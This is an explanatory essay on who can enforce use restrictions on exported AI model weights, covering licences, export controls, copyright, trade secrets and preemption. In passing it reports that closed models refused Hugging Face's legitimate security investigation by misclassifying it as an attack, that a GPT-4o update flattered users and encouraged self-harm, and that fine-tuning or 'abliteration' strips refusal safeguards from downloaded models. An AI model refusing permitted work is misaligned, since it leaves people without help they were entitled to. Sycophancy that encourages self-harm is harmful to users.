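# Use restrictions on exported AI model weights: who can enforce them, who may complain, and what remedies exist

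## Model weights, how they cross borders, and three kinds of use restriction

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns during training, and they hold most of what makes the model useful. Developers send weights to users in other countries, sometimes by publishing them for anyone to download and sometimes under a private contract. Many suppliers attach a use restriction, a term that forbids certain uses of weights the recipient may otherwise run, such as choosing military targets or passing the file to another country. These terms become difficult to enforce after delivery, because the recipient has a complete working copy on its own machines and the supplier usually cannot see what happens there. Whether anybody can still enforce them depends partly on how weights work and partly on who promised what to whom.

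### What weights are

An ice-cream seller wants to predict a day's sales from the temperature. The seller chooses the formula cones = a × temperature + b, records temperatures and sales for a summer, and finds that a = 12 and b = −90 fit the records best. At 25 degrees, the formula predicts sales of 210 cones. The formula is the model's architecture, fitting the numbers to the records is its training, and 12 and −90 are its weights. Anyone who copies the formula and the two numbers can make the same predictions without keeping any records.

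A large language model works the same way, but with billions of numbers and a much more complicated formula. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, describes weights as numerical values that determine the model's output for a given input. At two bytes per number, a hundred billion weights make a 200-gigabyte file, which fits on a portable drive, and the biggest models run to terabytes. The file can be copied exactly, and the first holder still has the original. Someone who receives one exported set of weights can make a thousand copies within a week, which they couldn't do with a missile or a reactor.

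Someone who has a copy of a leading model's weights needs little else to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the policy research organisation RAND, lists only computing power and the model's architecture as further requirements. RAND priced the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the holder might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. Training costs far more. RAND cites a reported $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The recipient of a weights file gets the result of that spending and needs nothing further from whoever paid for it.

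### Holding a copy and using a service

Most people who use AI never handle the weights. They use a chat window or software that sends requests over the internet to a model running on machines the developer controls. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), this lets the developer monitor usage, limit how fast requests come in, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, cut off a customer or shut the model down. The developer can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded. In an interview for CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper, with some companies controlling a customer's dealings with the helper and others letting the customer take the helper home.

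In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosted, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the old version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. That model had more than three million downloads a month when *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison.

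Governments can also use the control that a provider has over a model it hosts. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the company switched both off for every customer to be sure of complying. No files had to be retrieved, because no customer had a copy of the weights. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with extra safeguards.

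In July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs the best-known website for sharing models, was investigating a break-in to its servers by OpenAI's agents. The safeguards on leading closed models blocked the work because they misclassified it as an attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the firm instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own infrastructure, so none of the attacker's data left its systems. This use was legitimate, but the model's developer could not have seen or stopped it even if it had been harmful.

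Technical safeguards do not reliably enforce use restrictions. Someone who holds the weights can switch off any filter that sits outside the model, and can fine-tune the model itself, which means retraining it on new examples. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard, so developers can at most make the process laborious. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", slang for a model whose tendency to refuse requests somebody has removed. A use restriction on weights therefore depends mainly on people complying with it or on someone enforcing it.

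Some writers think this overstates the loss of control. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a bad actor would still have to download the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that American law can reach those companies. The point about downloading is weak, because the French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator to regulate. The point about servers is better, because large and heavily used models tend to need commercial data centres, as NTIA also notes, and data centres have identifiable owners and locations. But the article concedes that its argument doesn't extend to offshore facilities and foreign customers, and recipients of exported weights are normally abroad.

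### How weights reach another country

Public download is the most common route and the least controlled. The developer posts the file, and people around the world download it, mostly without the developer learning who they are. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* puts downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models at over a billion. Weights that anyone can download may still carry restrictions on their use. The law firm Cooley, in *Unlocking the Weights*, warns companies that open-weight models often come with custom terms on commercial use, redistribution and acceptable use, whereas open-source software mostly uses standard licences that grant broad rights.

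A supplier can instead negotiate with one recipient, such as a hospital group or a defence ministry, and hand over the weights under a signed agreement. The supplier then knows who has the weights and can show that the recipient accepted the terms. But the recipient's copy has no more technical restrictions than a downloaded one, and it may not stay with the recipient. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about Meta and Mistral AI. Meta's model leaked after the company had been giving the weights to approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed its leak on an employee of an early customer.

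The supplier can also install the weights in a foreign data centre and keep control of the machines. The weights cross the border, but local customers can only send requests to the model. RAND points out that most uses do not require reading the full weights, so the supplier can put them behind interfaces that resist copying. The supplier then keeps a host's powers, but the data centre is on the recipient state's territory, within reach of its courts and police. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. If a local firm instead downloads open weights and offers them as a service, that firm can monitor users and cut them off, but the developer still cannot.

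Weights can also cross borders through theft. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though they report other break-ins at leading AI companies. Weights are easier to guard than know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), observes that a company can isolate weights as a single digital object, while research techniques spread through documents, conversations and people's memories. A thief has agreed to nothing, so a use restriction that rests on the user's promise does not bind the thief, though other laws may.

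Distillation is a way of copying a model without moving its weights, so it falls outside these routes. A developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers until the new one picks up similar abilities. In September 2026, US law enforcement and intelligence officials accused Chinese companies of doing this to American models, as Rozen and Vicens (2026) reported in *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology*. A restriction on passing on the weights would not cover distillation, though some licences separately forbid using a model's outputs to train a competitor.

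### Three instruments that can carry a restriction

The most familiar kind of use restriction is a licence, the private terms on which a developer lets others use its weights. The user promises the developer to follow those terms, either by signing a contract or by accepting them before a download. No government needs to be involved. NTIA says that licences with use and redistribution limits "can be hard to enforce". One reason is that a person who gets the file from a friend may never have accepted any terms.

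An export licence is a government's permit to send a controlled item abroad, and the government can attach conditions to it. The exporter promises its own government that it will meet those conditions, and the recipient abroad is not a party to the permit. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the June 2026 order to Anthropic required the company to obtain such a licence before any export or transfer of the two models, even to its own foreign employees. The government may also ask the recipient for an end-use assurance, which is a promise about how it will use the item, or may write rules that claim to apply to the item after it has left the country. The United States wrote a rule of this second kind for AI chips in November 2026. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the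 rule puts duties on companies outside the United States that already hold the hardware.

The last kind of use restriction is a promise between states. The recipient state promises the supplying state that it will respect the limits, and usually that it will make people on its territory respect them. The agreement might not mention the developer or the user. The US government considered something like this for chips in early 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, a draft rule would probably have required any organisation putting 200,000 or more of Nvidia's GB300 processors in one country to hold direct talks with the US government, including government-to-government national security assurances. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft.

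A single delivery can be subject to all three kinds of restriction, and a different party may be answerable under each. Suppose a developer supplies weights to a foreign shipping company for planning routes, on condition that nobody uses them for military purposes, and the shipping company gives a copy to its country's navy. The shipping company has broken its promise to the developer, but the navy never promised the developer anything. The developer may have to explain itself to its own government under the export licence, even though it had no part in passing on the copy. If the two states had an agreement, the recipient state has to answer to the supplying state for what its navy did.

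### Standing, privity and remedy

Three legal ideas decide what anyone can do about the navy.

Standing is the right to bring a particular complaint. If a bar plays loud music until four in the morning, the family next door can take it to court, but someone 300 kilometres away who reads about it in a newspaper cannot, because the noise doesn't harm them in a way the law recognises.

Privity is the rule that a contract normally binds only the people who made it, and that only they can enforce it. Suppose Anna sells her piano to Ben, who promises never to let it leave the town. Ben gives it to Carla, who takes it to the coast. Anna has a contract claim against Ben but not against Carla, who promised her nothing. One exception covers third-party beneficiaries, people outside a contract who may enforce it because the parties meant it to benefit them. If Anna pays a tuner to look after Carla's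 piano, Carla can enforce that contract against the tuner in many legal systems.

A remedy is what the winner of a complaint gets. If a tenant keeps a dog in breach of the lease, a court might make the tenant pay for the damage, order the dog removed, or give the landlord the flat back. With model weights, a court can still award money or order someone to stop, but recovering the weights is hard. Even if the recipient returns the file or deletes it in front of witnesses, nobody will know whether another copy exists.

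### Four questions for any restriction

Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution, frequently across jurisdictions. The person who eventually misuses a model may be several steps removed from anyone who agreed to be bound by a use restriction.

The developer, the supplying state and the people harmed by misuse all have an interest in who may complain about it, but that interest alone does not give them standing. The people harmed are in an especially awkward position because they will rarely have been party to any agreement.

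A breach is harder to prove when the weights have been downloaded. A host has records of what its customers asked for. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), there is no central point from which to observe the use of downloaded weights. Developers can try to embed a watermark in a model's output, or a fingerprint in the model that identifies later versions of it, but both are harder to keep intact once users can alter the weights. A fingerprint that survives proves only where a model came from, so a developer that found its fingerprint in the navy's software would still have to show what the navy was doing with the model.

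If the complainant proves a breach involving a hosted model, the remedy can be as simple as closing the user's account. Once the recipient has its own copy of the weights, the remedy has to target the recipient instead, for example through damages or a refusal to supply the next model.

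## The view that licence terms can bind the user

Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) rest on the idea that a developer who cannot switch off a downloaded model can still sue the person who misuses it. The licences let people run, change and share a model but forbid a list of uses, which anyone who takes the model agrees to. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) sets out the case for them. Several of its authors belong to the initiative behind the licences.

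This view began with the complaint that companies and public bodies had published dozens of ethical guidelines for AI that nobody could enforce. Legislation was enforceable but slow, and the people writing it often had no experience of computing. A developer can write a licence immediately, without waiting for legislation, and may have claims for breach of contract and for infringement of intellectual property, such as copyright, if a user breaks it.

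Contractor and colleagues don't expect many of these claims to reach court. Big companies have lawyers who read a software licence before engineers may use the software, so restrictions are "likely to be self-enforced to avoid the risk of expensive litigation". That seems right for a bank or a hospital group, but less obviously right for an anonymous user, or for a foreign army that doesn't expect to appear in an American court.

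Vague terms also weaken the deterrent. The licence for JSON, a common data format, includes the sentence "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil", and Contractor and colleagues point out that most users can persuade themselves they aren't evil. They prefer narrow clauses. One of their samples bans using a weather model trained on data from the northeastern United States to make forecasts for anywhere else.

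They acknowledge that a developer may never find out about a breach, so they suggest that contracts require annual audits or regular reports. They also recognise that an independent developer who has posted a model for free can't easily enforce a licence against a large corporation, so they propose public lists of violations and volunteer lawyers who would bring claims together.

Licence terms that restrict how models are used have spread. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found RAIL licences on 12.1% of the models on Hugging Face, compared with 61.5% for open-source licences, and listed Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek among the well-known models that had used such terms. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) supports the spread because it gives options to developers who worry about misuse, but calls for standard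 wording. Enforcement has received less attention than drafting. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that all ten leading developers in a 2023 survey published their prohibited uses, but only three disclosed how they enforced them.

### What real clauses forbid and require

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 under the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025). The licence incorporates the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), so a breach of the policy is a breach of the licence. Under the policy, users agree not to use the model, or let others use it, for purposes that include "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". They also agree not to remove safety measures intentionally, so someone who strips out Llama 4's tendency to refuse requests has probably broken the policy, even if they do nothing else with the model.

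The Chinese developer DeepSeek used shorter wording in the licence for its early models. Users agree not to use the model "For military use in any way" (DeepSeek, 2023).

Both companies tried to make these limits bind later recipients of the model. Anyone who distributes Llama 4, or a modified version of it, must include a copy of Meta's agreement, and Meta treats anyone who uses any part of the model as having agreed to the terms. DeepSeek required anyone who passed its model on to write the same restrictions into an enforceable agreement with the next user. Its unusually wide definition of a derivative included distilled models, which were supposed to inherit the military ban even though no weights had been transferred.

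In the earlier example, a shipping company gave the navy a copy of its route-planning model. Under terms like Meta's, the developer can argue that the navy accepted the licence by running the model, but a court may not be convinced if the navy never saw the terms. Under terms like DeepSeek's, the shipping company should have made the navy sign an agreement. If it didn't, the developer has a clear complaint against the shipping company and a much weaker one against the navy.

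The licences differ most in what happens after a breach. Meta may terminate the Llama 4 agreement if the user breaches any term, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it. DeepSeek's 2023 licence has no deletion clause, and it calls the user's copyright permission "irrevocable". DeepSeek did reserve a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but that is of little help when the model runs on somebody else's disconnected machine. The sample licence by Contractor and colleagues goes furthest, as it would let the developer disable the software through built-in instructions, take possession of every copy, or demand a written certificate that the user has destroyed them all. If the certificate later proved false, it would be useful evidence against the user.

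### What the 2026 releases kept

Several of the best-known developers have since dropped these clauses. DeepSeek released its V4 models in April under the standard MIT licence, as Willison (2026) noted in *DeepSeek V4* and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* confirms. The MIT licence lets people do almost anything with the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. The V4 terms therefore no longer include the military ban or the duty to pass it on.

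Google made a similar change. Its *Gemma Terms of Use* bound users of its earlier open-weight models to a separate policy on prohibited uses. *Gemma 4* (2026) announced that the new models would carry the Apache 2.0 licence, another standard open-source licence with no list of forbidden uses, and praised the licence's "well-understood terms". Meta followed in August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model. The model card, reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, gives the licence as Apache 2.0 and also points to a usage policy. The Apache licence doesn't incorporate outside policies, so a breach of that policy alone probably wouldn't end anyone's right to use the model.

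Other developers still restrict use. MiniMax (2026), another Chinese company, forbids users of its M2.7 model to support "any military purpose" and requires written permission for commercial use. In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) set conditions for anyone who downloads the company's weights.

Contractor and colleagues anticipated the commercial problem. They cited research showing that permissive licences drew more contributors to open-source software, sometimes until people abandoned a competing project with stricter terms. They also noted that Apache 2.0 lets people put new restrictions on their own modified versions. A supplier could therefore adapt Gemma 4 for hospitals and ban military use of the adapted model, but an army could still download the original without any obligation to the supplier.

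A serious difficulty for the private-enforcement view, unrelated to courts, is that a ban on one model restrains a military user only if the unrestricted models are noticeably worse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had no ban, and it appeared to be the largest open-weight model available when Willison wrote about it in April.

### Conditions and covenants

The legal force of a restriction depends heavily on whether it is a condition of the permission or a covenant, which is a promise made alongside the permission. Suppose a farmer lets a neighbour cross a field provided that the neighbour keeps their dog on a lead. This is a condition, so if the dog runs loose, the permission no longer applies and the neighbour is trespassing. Now suppose the farmer gives permission outright, and the neighbour promises in return to paint the gate. This promise is a covenant, so if the gate stays unpainted, the neighbour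 has broken a promise but isn't a trespasser.

A copyright licence is permission to copy. A user who breaks a condition of the licence is copying without permission, which is infringement, whereas breaking a covenant is only a breach of contract.

The difference between contract and copyright remedies is largest when the product is free. Contract damages normally compensate for lost money, and a developer who gave the model away has lost no sale. Under copyright, an American court can order an infringer to stop. If the owner registered the work in time, the court can also award up to $150,000 for a wilful infringement without proof of loss. Copyright also binds people who never agreed to the licence. These advantages depend on copyright protecting model weights, and in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) doubt that it does.

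Two American appeals decisions show when a licence term is a condition rather than a promise. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), Robert Jacobsen ran a project that gave away software for controlling model railways. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of the project's files into a commercial product and left out the authors' names and other notices that the licence required. The trial court treated those requirements as promises and refused an injunction. The appeals court disagreed because the licence allowed copying "provided that" the user met its terms, and under California law those words usually create a condition. Katzer could therefore be an infringer even though the software was free.

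*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) went the other way on copyright. MDY sold a program that played the online game World of Warcraft automatically, which the game's terms prohibited. Blizzard, the publisher, argued that players who used the program infringed its copyright, because the game copies itself into the computer's memory whenever it runs, and that MDY was liable for helping them. The court held that the ban was a covenant. It added that breaking a licence term amounts to infringement only if the breach involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. Cheating at a game doesn't. (MDY still lost on a separate claim, about getting round Blizzard's software for detecting cheats.)

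A military-use ban looks a lot like Blizzard's ban on cheating. Meta worded its ban as a promise, "You agree you will not use", and chose California law for the licence. Elsewhere, Meta withholds permission outright. The policy that contains the ban grants people and companies based in the European Union no rights in Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. The licence grants no rights to companies with more than 700 million monthly users until Meta agrees. A judge could reasonably conclude from this contrast that the military ban is only a promise. Even rewording the ban as a limit on permission might not be enough, because picking a target with a model's help is not an act of copying or distribution.

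Rules about passing weights on are more likely to be enforceable through copyright, because distribution is one of the exclusive rights. DeepSeek's 2023 licence let people distribute the model "provided that You meet the following conditions", which is close to the wording in Jacobsen's case. Chinese law governs that licence, so the American decisions are only a guide. MiniMax likewise grants permission "subject to" numbered conditions, but it put the military ban in an appendix that begins "You agree you will not use".

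Terminating the licence gives a developer another route to a copyright claim. Once Meta ends a user's licence, any further copying is unlicensed, whichever term the user breached. This makes the deletion clause more useful than it looks. But Meta must first find out about the breach, and a developer that has granted an irrevocable licence will struggle to terminate it.

### Secret weights under a signed contract

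The case for private enforcement is strongest when the developer has never published the weights and supplies them to one customer under a negotiated contract. The contract identifies the customer and proves its consent, and it can require the audits and reports that Contractor and colleagues recommend. It can also fix a sum that the customer must pay for each breach, so that the developer does not have to prove a financial loss. The developer can also threaten to withhold the next model, which would not deter someone who could download it anyway.

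Trade-secret law adds a claim that does not depend on copyright. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that is valuable because others don't have it, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Unpublished weights fit that description well. The Act covers people who use a secret without consent despite a duty to keep it confidential or limit its use. A customer who received weights for route planning under such a duty, and then used them for targeting, could be liable under the Act as well as the contract.

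The Act also applies to some people who signed no contract. If the shipping company passes secret weights to the navy, and the navy knows or has reason to know that the company had no right to share them, the developer has a claim against the navy. This closes much of the gap left by privity, though collecting on a judgment against a foreign navy is a separate problem.

The protection lasts only while the weights remain secret. If a customer's employee posts the file online, the developer can sue the employee and perhaps the customer. It will have a much weaker case against a stranger who downloads the file a year later, when thousands of people already have it. A developer that publishes its weights loses this protection immediately.

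Even with a signed contract, the developer has to find out what the customer is doing. A hospital group might accept an annual audit, but a defence ministry is unlikely to let a foreign company's auditors inspect its targeting systems, and a supplier that wants the sale may not insist on it.

### California's statutory licence term

California has written private enforcement into a statute. Its AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires certain providers of generative AI to put hidden markers in the content their systems produce, so that people can identify it as machine-made. According to Henderson and Lemley, a provider that licenses its system must require by contract that the licensee keep the marking function working. If the provider learns that a licensee has changed the system so that it can no longer add the markers, the provider has 96 hours to revoke the licence, and the licensee must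 then stop using the system.

The last duty, the most interesting one for model weights, comes from the statute as well as the contract, so it doesn't matter whether the licence term was a condition or a covenant. The provider also can't ignore a breach to keep a customer happy, as it normally could under a private licence.

But the 96 hours start only when the provider discovers the change, which will rarely happen with downloaded weights. The Act is also hard to reconcile with open-source licences. The copyright permission in Apache 2.0, for example, is irrevocable by its terms, so a provider covered by the Act would have trouble using that licence without extra terms. The term that the Act requires concerns labels on content. California has not required anyone to ban military use, although a legislature could use the same design to do so.

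### The military uses of Llama

On November 1, 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had used an early Llama model to build ChatBIT, a military tool intended to gather intelligence and support operational decisions. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said this use was unauthorised.

Three days later Meta announced that it would make Llama available to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. Business Standard's *Meta gives US military access to its AI* adds that the exception reportedly extended to similar agencies in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. TechRadar names Lockheed Martin and Oracle among the partners. Oracle was using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster.

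Meta could have sent the Chinese researchers a notice ending any licence they held and demanding that they delete the model. This would have cost little and made any later use plainly unlicensed, but Meta could not have checked whether they complied. If they had posted ChatBIT on a public site, Meta could have asked the site to take it down.

A lawsuit would have been harder. Meta had given the model away, so it would have struggled to show a financial loss, and researchers at a Chinese military institution had little reason to obey a California court. Meta also couldn't threaten to withhold the next version, since it published Llama 4 for general download five months later. It did have unusually good proof of the breach, because the researchers had described their work in an academic paper, which most military users won't do.

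Meta's inaction was typical of the industry. Henderson and Lemley found that, as of late 2024, no model developer had pursued a violator for money or an injunction, though developers had suspended some accounts on hosted platforms. These are some of the richest companies in the world, so legal costs don't explain the inaction. Meta's interest in keeping its models out of China also seems limited. On October 15, 2026, it released an open-weight version of Muse Spark, which has 816 billion parameters according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Alexandr Wang, speaking for Meta, expects developers in China to use the model and regards foreign adoption as a good thing.

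The American half of the episode gives some support to the case for RAIL licences. Meta evidently thought that US agencies and defence contractors needed a formal exception, which suggests that organisations with legal departments took the ban seriously. The ban did not stop the researchers behind ChatBIT. A licence that restrains a country's own contractors but not a rival's military does close to the opposite of what most people would want from a limit on exported weights.

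Meta probably did not breach its own policy in law by making the exception, although Business Standard describes it as an apparent breach. The policy binds Llama's users, and Meta is free to release them from it. Llama 4 came out the following April with the military ban still in its published terms, so the ban continued to apply to everyone without separate permission. Meta didn't need the consent of others who may have cared about the ban, including people whom a military system built on Llama could harm, because Llama's users had made their promise to Meta alone.

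## The view that most licence terms would fail in court

Meta may have left the ChatBIT researchers alone partly because its legal case was weak. Henderson and Lemley, a computer scientist at Princeton and a law professor at Stanford, argue that most use restrictions on AI models would struggle in an American court. Copyright probably doesn't cover weights, which leaves little for a copyright licence to cover. A developer who sues for breach of contract instead must show that copyright law does not preempt the claim and that the defendant agreed to the terms.

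### Why copyright probably doesn't cover weights

American copyright protects only what a human has created. In March 2023 the US Copyright Office applied this rule to text and pictures made with AI. It compared a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, who decides how to carry them out. If a machine makes those decisions, nobody owns copyright in the result. A federal appeals court confirmed the human-authorship rule in March 2025, in a case about a picture whose owner had named a machine as its only author.

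Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning applies to weights. The ice-cream seller in the earlier example chose a formula and recorded a summer's sales, but the fitting produced the numbers 12 and −90. The developer of a large language model likewise chooses the training data and the method, and an automated process then sets billions of numbers that nobody picked individually.

Copyright also excludes anything purely functional, such as a procedure or a method of operation. Weights determine how a model turns an input into an output, so they look functional. But ordinary software is functional too, and American courts have protected it since the 1980s, even as ones and zeros that no human can read. Henderson and Lemley answer that those ones and zeros are a translation of code that a programmer wrote, whereas weights don't translate anything a person wrote.

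The argument from function seems the safer of the two. A company that spends months choosing examples to give its model a particular manner has made many creative decisions, and a judge might find more authorship in them than in a one-line prompt. But the company would find it much harder to explain what is expressive about any of the resulting numbers.

Developers have some fallback arguments, but none is strong. They could claim copyright in the weights as a compilation of training data. But the United States has no separate right in databases, and in 1991 the Supreme Court refused copyright for a telephone directory because listing everybody takes no creativity. Collecting everything on the public internet doesn't either. A developer could also make a model memorise texts that the developer owns, and then claim that anyone who copies the weights copies the texts. But this would support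 the authors and newspapers who are suing AI companies on the theory that models contain copies of their work. Copyright probably does protect the small program that runs the weights, but users can easily switch to another one.

If Henderson and Lemley are right that copyright is unlikely to protect model weights, the distinction between conditions and covenants matters little. Wording a restriction as a condition, with "provided that", has little effect when the user never needed permission to copy. Termination would also have little effect, because a user whose licence Meta has ended would infringe nothing by making further copies. American courts haven't settled whether copyright protects weights. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, also think it unlikely, but found no settled precedent.

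### Weights in Europe, Britain and China

European Union law protects an author's own intellectual creation, which again suggests that the author must be human. Henderson and Lemley cite European and Canadian scholars with similar doubts about weights. But the EU also has a database right, which protects substantial investment in a collection of data, even if no creativity was involved. That seems promising for a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train.

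The EU's database right probably doesn't cover model weights. The Database Directive covers collections of independent items that people can look up one by one, and a single weight has no meaning by itself. The EU's Court of Justice also held in 2004, in a case about lists of racehorses, that only money spent on gathering, checking or presenting data counts towards the right, not money spent on creating it. Training creates the weights, so its costs probably wouldn't count. The right also generally belongs to makers based in the EU, which rules out most American and Chinese developers.

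Britain kept its own database right after leaving the EU, but another, unusual rule may help developers more. Under the 1988 copyright act, copyright in a computer-generated work with no human author goes to whoever made the arrangements necessary to create it. A company that organises a training run fits that description fairly well. The company would still have to persuade a judge that a file of weights is a literary work, as computer programs are, and that it is original. Courts usually tie originality to a human mind. In December 2024 the government began consulting on whether to abolish the rule.

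Two European rulings in November 2025 considered whether a model's weights contain copies of the works used to train it. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that an image model was not an infringing copy of its training photographs, because its weights didn't store them. A week later, in *GEMA v OpenAI*, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorised. Neither court decided whether a developer owns its weights. If the Munich view prevails, some of the copyright in a weights file will belong to songwriters, who have no stake in the developer's use policy.

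Chinese courts have been more generous to people who work with AI. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court gave a man copyright in a picture he had generated by writing and adjusting prompts. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court protected a model's weights under unfair competition law instead. Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, had trained a model that turns faces into comic-style drawings, and the court ruled against a rival camera app that offered a filter with the same structure and parameters. A developer could use that ruling against a business that copies its weights to win customers, but it would be much less useful against a navy, which doesn't compete with the developer.

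### How copyright law can block a contract claim

A developer without copyright in its model weights can still sue a user for breach of contract. In the United States this claim may be preempted, because copyright is federal law, contract is mostly state law, and federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Congress left facts, ideas and telephone listings free for anyone to copy, so a company that bans copying them through its terms of use is seeking protection that Congress refused to give.

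American courts disagree about how far this goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), Matthew Zeidenberg bought a telephone directory on disc at the consumer price and sold access to the listings online, although the licence in the box banned commercial use. The appeals court in Chicago enforced the licence because copyright binds everyone, but a contract binds only the people who make it. Many other courts have followed the decision.

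The appeals court in New York took a different approach in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius ran a website where fans typed out the lyrics of songs it didn't own. It accused Google of breaching the site's terms by displaying transcriptions taken from it. The court rejected the claim because Genius wanted control over copying, which copyright law already governs.

Henderson and Lemley find that case almost identical to a ban on using a chatbot's answers to train a rival model. The developer doesn't own the answers, and the term restricts how people copy and reuse them. Henderson and Lemley expect such anti-competition terms to fare worst in court. Judges could also reject them under competition law, or under a doctrine that stops copyright owners from using their rights to control more than copyright covers. An appeals court applied that doctrine in 1990 against a software company whose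 licence barred customers from writing competing software for 99 years. Henderson and Lemley also see some hypocrisy, since the AI developers who impose these terms defend their own copying of the public internet as fair use.

Responsible-use terms should do better in court because they mostly restrict what people do with a model. A ban on impersonating someone protects privacy, and a ban on writing malicious code protects public safety. Henderson and Lemley think courts are most likely to enforce specific terms that have the least to do with copying.

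This reasoning helps a ban on military use, since choosing a target isn't copying, but it doesn't help a ban on passing the weights to anyone else. If copyright doesn't protect the weights, that ban looks like an attempt to recreate copyright's control over distribution.

Even responsible-use terms could fail under a broader version of preemption. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), the social network X sued a company that collected and sold public posts. William Alsup, a federal judge in California, dismissed the claims because enforcing X's terms would have created a private copyright system that interfered with what Congress wanted copyright law to achieve. This reasoning could matter a good deal for Llama 4's licence, because Meta chose California law to govern it.

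However, Alsup said the ruling was not about an arm's-length contract between two sophisticated parties. X had imposed its terms on hundreds of millions of people. A negotiated agreement to supply weights to a foreign defence ministry is much closer to the kind of contract that Alsup excluded from his ruling. Preemption is therefore a serious threat to the public licences on open-weight models and a much smaller one to signed supply contracts.

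### Whether the user agreed to anything

A contract also needs agreement. American courts readily enforce terms when the user had to click a button to accept them, and are more sceptical when the terms were behind a link the user may never have noticed. Meta makes people accept its terms before they download Llama from the official source, and so does the image-model developer Stability AI. But other people regularly upload the same models elsewhere with the terms changed or missing. Henderson and Lemley found a public page where anyone could use one of Stability AI's models without seeing any terms.

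Meta lost a case on a similar point in January 2024, when a California court held that Facebook's and Instagram's terms didn't prohibit a company from collecting public data without logging in.

Privity is a bigger obstacle to enforcing the licence against later recipients such as the navy, which received the file from the shipping company and never accepted the terms. Courts have occasionally enforced a contract term against later recipients of a physical object or a piece of software, but they are reluctant to do so when the supplier has no property rights in what it supplied. Unless the weights were a trade secret, the developer probably has no claim against the navy.

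Developers also can't easily treat the removal of safeguards as hacking. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that a person who may lawfully access something doesn't break the main American hacking statute merely by misusing it. Someone who has downloaded a model already has access to all of it. The Copyright Office also concluded in 2024 that fine-tuning a model to avoid its guardrails doesn't violate the separate ban on breaking digital locks. A developer who objects to the "abliterated" models on Hugging Face can probably rely only on its licence.

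### Terms that go missing

Even a valid term has little effect if it never reaches the person using the model. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) traced AI products from training datasets on Hugging Face, through the models trained on them, to applications on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They focused on chains in which every dataset, model and application had an MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD label. These permissive licences require little of anyone who passes the material on, mainly that they include the licence text and the copyright notice.

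Hardly any of the models met even that requirement. Of 4,077 models, 171 (4.2%) came with the full licence text, and 132 (3.2%) had both the text and a notice naming the copyright holder. The share was no higher among fifteen of the most-followed organisations on Hugging Face, where seven of 462 models and datasets had both. On GitHub, 74.2% of the applications had both. Jewitt and colleagues suspect that the design of the two sites explains much of the gap, because GitHub users expect to find a licence file, while Hugging Face displays a label taken from the model's description.

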